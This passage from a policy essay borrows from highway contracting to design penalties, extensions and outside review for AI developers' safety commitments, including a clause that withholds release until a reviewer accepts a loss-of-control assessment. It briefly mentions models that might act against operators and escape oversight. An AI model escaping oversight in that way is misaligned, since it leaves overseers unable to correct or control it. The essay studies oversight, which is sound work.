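Buyers can also tie pay to measured quality. Since 2002, Florida has used test results to estimate how much of a contractor's asphalt falls within the specified limits, and has adjusted the contractor's pay based on that estimate. The state combines several properties into one pay factor. If density counted for 60 percent and asphalt content for 40 percent, a contractor that earned 105 percent of the standard rate for density and 90 percent for asphalt content would receive 99 percent overall.

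*Impact of Incentive/Disincentive Specifications on Long-Term Asphalt Pavement Performance* (Lee and Nabizadeh, 2022) found that asphalt with a higher pay factor was less likely to crack or lose stones from its surface, but that the pay factor was only weakly related to rutting. These results indicate that Florida was measuring properties that matter to how pavement performs, but they don't show that the payments led contractors to build better roads.

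Florida originally chose the weights from experience and engineering judgment. In Lee and Nabizadeh's simulations, the weights it adopted in 2019 made cracking and stone loss much less likely than the 2002 weights did. The state took years to improve its formula even though asphalt is well understood.

An AI regulator would have no comparable record linking test results to later accidents. If it charged lower fees to developers that ran more tests, developers could run many easy tests to get the discount. Brundage and colleagues warn of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which people pursue a measure instead of the goal it stands for. A quality payment also has to be large enough to compete with the reward for speed. On Kentucky's highways, the reward for speed was far larger than the bonus for good materials.

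### Extensions and charges that rise gradually

A law could extend deadlines for causes outside a developer's control, such as a reviewer who starts late. It could also allow more time when evaluators discover a new danger. This second extension would do the most for safety but would also be the easiest to abuse, because a developer can always find something else to study. An outsider should therefore confirm that the problem is real. Minnesota's highway engineers did a similar check, and contractors do not seem to have abused the extra days.

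A daily charge that starts low and rises over time lets a developer finish careful work but still makes long neglect expensive. Suppose a developer owes $10,000 a day for the first 30 days, $50,000 a day for the next 30, and $250,000 a day after that. An assessment delivered 20 days late would cost it $200,000, compared with $20 million at the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum. An assessment delivered 90 days late would cost it $9.3 million.

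The evidence for starting with a low charge is indirect. The California highway simulations suggest that charging contractors a tenth of the cost of delay would bring most of the benefit, but they did not include charges that rose over time. A rising charge also puts the most pressure on a team that is already far behind, so the buyer would still need to check its work.

### Two clauses for the same promise

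Suppose a developer promises to publish a loss-of-control assessment before it releases a model. The assessment examines whether the model might act against its operators' wishes and escape their oversight. The developer plans to release the model on June 30, but a careful assessment would take until July 20, and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million.

A weak clause might read:

> The developer will publish a loss-of-control assessment by June 30. If no document has appeared by then, it will pay $1 million.

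A stronger clause might read:

> 1. The developer will not release the model, or put it to general use inside the company, until an outside reviewer accepts its loss-of-control assessment.
> 2. The regulator chooses the reviewer and pays it from a levy on all developers. The reviewer has access to the model, test records and staff, and applies criteria that the regulator has already published.
> 3. If the developer gives two weeks' notice that the assessment will be late, it pays $10,000 a week for the reviewer's lost time. It pays nothing for delays that the reviewer or regulator causes.
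> 4. If the developer releases the model before the reviewer accepts the assessment, it gives up all revenue from the model until the reviewer does, and also pays $100 million.
> 5. If the developer finds an honest mistake in an accepted assessment, reports it within seven days and corrects it, it pays at most $1 million.
> 6. If the developer hides results, falsifies records or shows the reviewer a different model from the one it releases, it pays 3 percent of its annual revenue.

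The low charge for honest mistakes resembles the safe harbors that Brundage and colleagues describe. Under these rules, a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a reduced penalty or none. The rules exclude certain serious or bad-faith violations. Without that exclusion, a developer could deliberately release a model early, then seek the reduced penalty by disclosing the violation a week later.

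The table shows how the developer might respond to each clause.

| Response | Weak clause | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| Add resources | Little reason to, since a short document is cheap | Worthwhile if extra staff bring acceptance sooner |
| Cut quality | Easy, since any document counts | Risks rejection and a longer wait, unless the reviewer misses it |
| Redefine the promise | Call a brief statement an assessment | Harder, since the regulator sets the criteria, but the developer can lobby to weaken them |
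| Conceal | Seldom necessary | More tempting, since a bad result delays release, but far more expensive if discovered |
| Seek an extension | Not available | Cheap with early notice |
| Pay | Cheaper than waiting | Unprofitable, since the developer gives up the revenue from early release |

Under the weak clause, the developer could publish ten superficial pages on June 30, release the model and owe nothing. If it published nothing, it would pay $1 million to avoid a delay costing about $143 million in lost business. Under the stronger clause, waiting until July 20 would cost the same amount in lost business, and the late notice would add only about $30,000. The developer would still want to finish quickly, but it could no longer decide for itself that the work was finished.

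Developers might still hide problems. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the penalty would be $1.5 billion. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $300 million, the same as the cost of six weeks of delay. If correcting a problem would take three months, the developer could still save money by hiding it. A regulator would therefore need better ways to find hidden results. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers, random checks of logs, and auditors who work inside the company with at least as much access as its employees.

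Auditors inside the company could also shorten the wait by working while the developer does its own assessment. If they began a ten-week audit only after the developer had finished, the delay would cost $500 million, hundreds of times the likely fee for a moderate-assurance audit. American regulators already place staff inside nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions.

### Captured reviewers and immature standards

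A reviewer who works beside a company's staff for months may come to share their outlook or hope for more work from the company. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. At Boeing, 39 percent of the employees who were supposed to represent the aviation regulator's interests reported undue pressure from management. Paying reviewers through a levy should help, but there is little evidence on which payment method works best. Brundage and colleagues call for more research instead of recommending one.

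Reviewers can also run out of time. Outside AI evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks, and often get only days. With $50 million a week at stake, a developer would press them for a quick answer. That pressure could make them more lenient, since patent examiners approved more applications when they had less time for each. The stronger clause should therefore guarantee a minimum review period and never treat a reviewer's silence as acceptance. The regulator would also have to respect a reviewer's refusal, which the Navy failed to do when it accepted ships against its inspectors' advice.

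The lack of standards is harder to fix. If two competent reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same assessment, a large penalty would depend partly on which of them the regulator chose. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often auditors agree when given the same evidence. Until agreement is high, a reviewer could rule only on whether the developer properly ran a published list of tests, and give a separate public opinion on whether the developer's conclusion was sound. That would make the ruling more predictable, but a developer could pass every test and still miss a danger the list doesn't cover.

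There may not be enough reviewers either. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. A sudden legal requirement could lead auditors to do rushed, shallow reviews. Some might also refuse to review the riskiest models for fear of lawsuits. Legislators could protect auditors who follow good practice, but they would have to make sure someone remained liable for any harm.

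Penalties may not suit research of uncertain length. If a developer promised to find a reliable way to detect hidden abilities by December, a fine would encourage the team to choose an easier question or declare a doubtful method reliable. An extension would not solve this, because nobody could say how much of the delay was reasonable. The developer could instead promise a set amount of staff time and computing power. An auditor could check that the developer had provided them, though the developer might still use them badly.

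### Choosing between penalties and public reporting

Penalties work best for commitments that outsiders can check and developers can control. Reporting an incident within 15 days meets both conditions, as does keeping test records or withholding a model until a reviewer accepts its assessment. A modest daily charge is enough for a late incident report, but the penalty for releasing a model early has to exceed what the developer gains by doing so. Regular risk reports could carry a small late charge if outsiders also reviewed their quality.

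Public reporting suits open-ended research and long security projects better, like many of the goals in Anthropic's Roadmap. A developer should publish the original goal and date, what it finished, and what it dropped and why, so critics can see if it has quietly narrowed the goal. A regulator could still fine it for a missing or false progress report. A team that honestly reported in December that its detection method had failed would owe nothing, but a developer that claimed success against its own test results would face the penalty for concealment.
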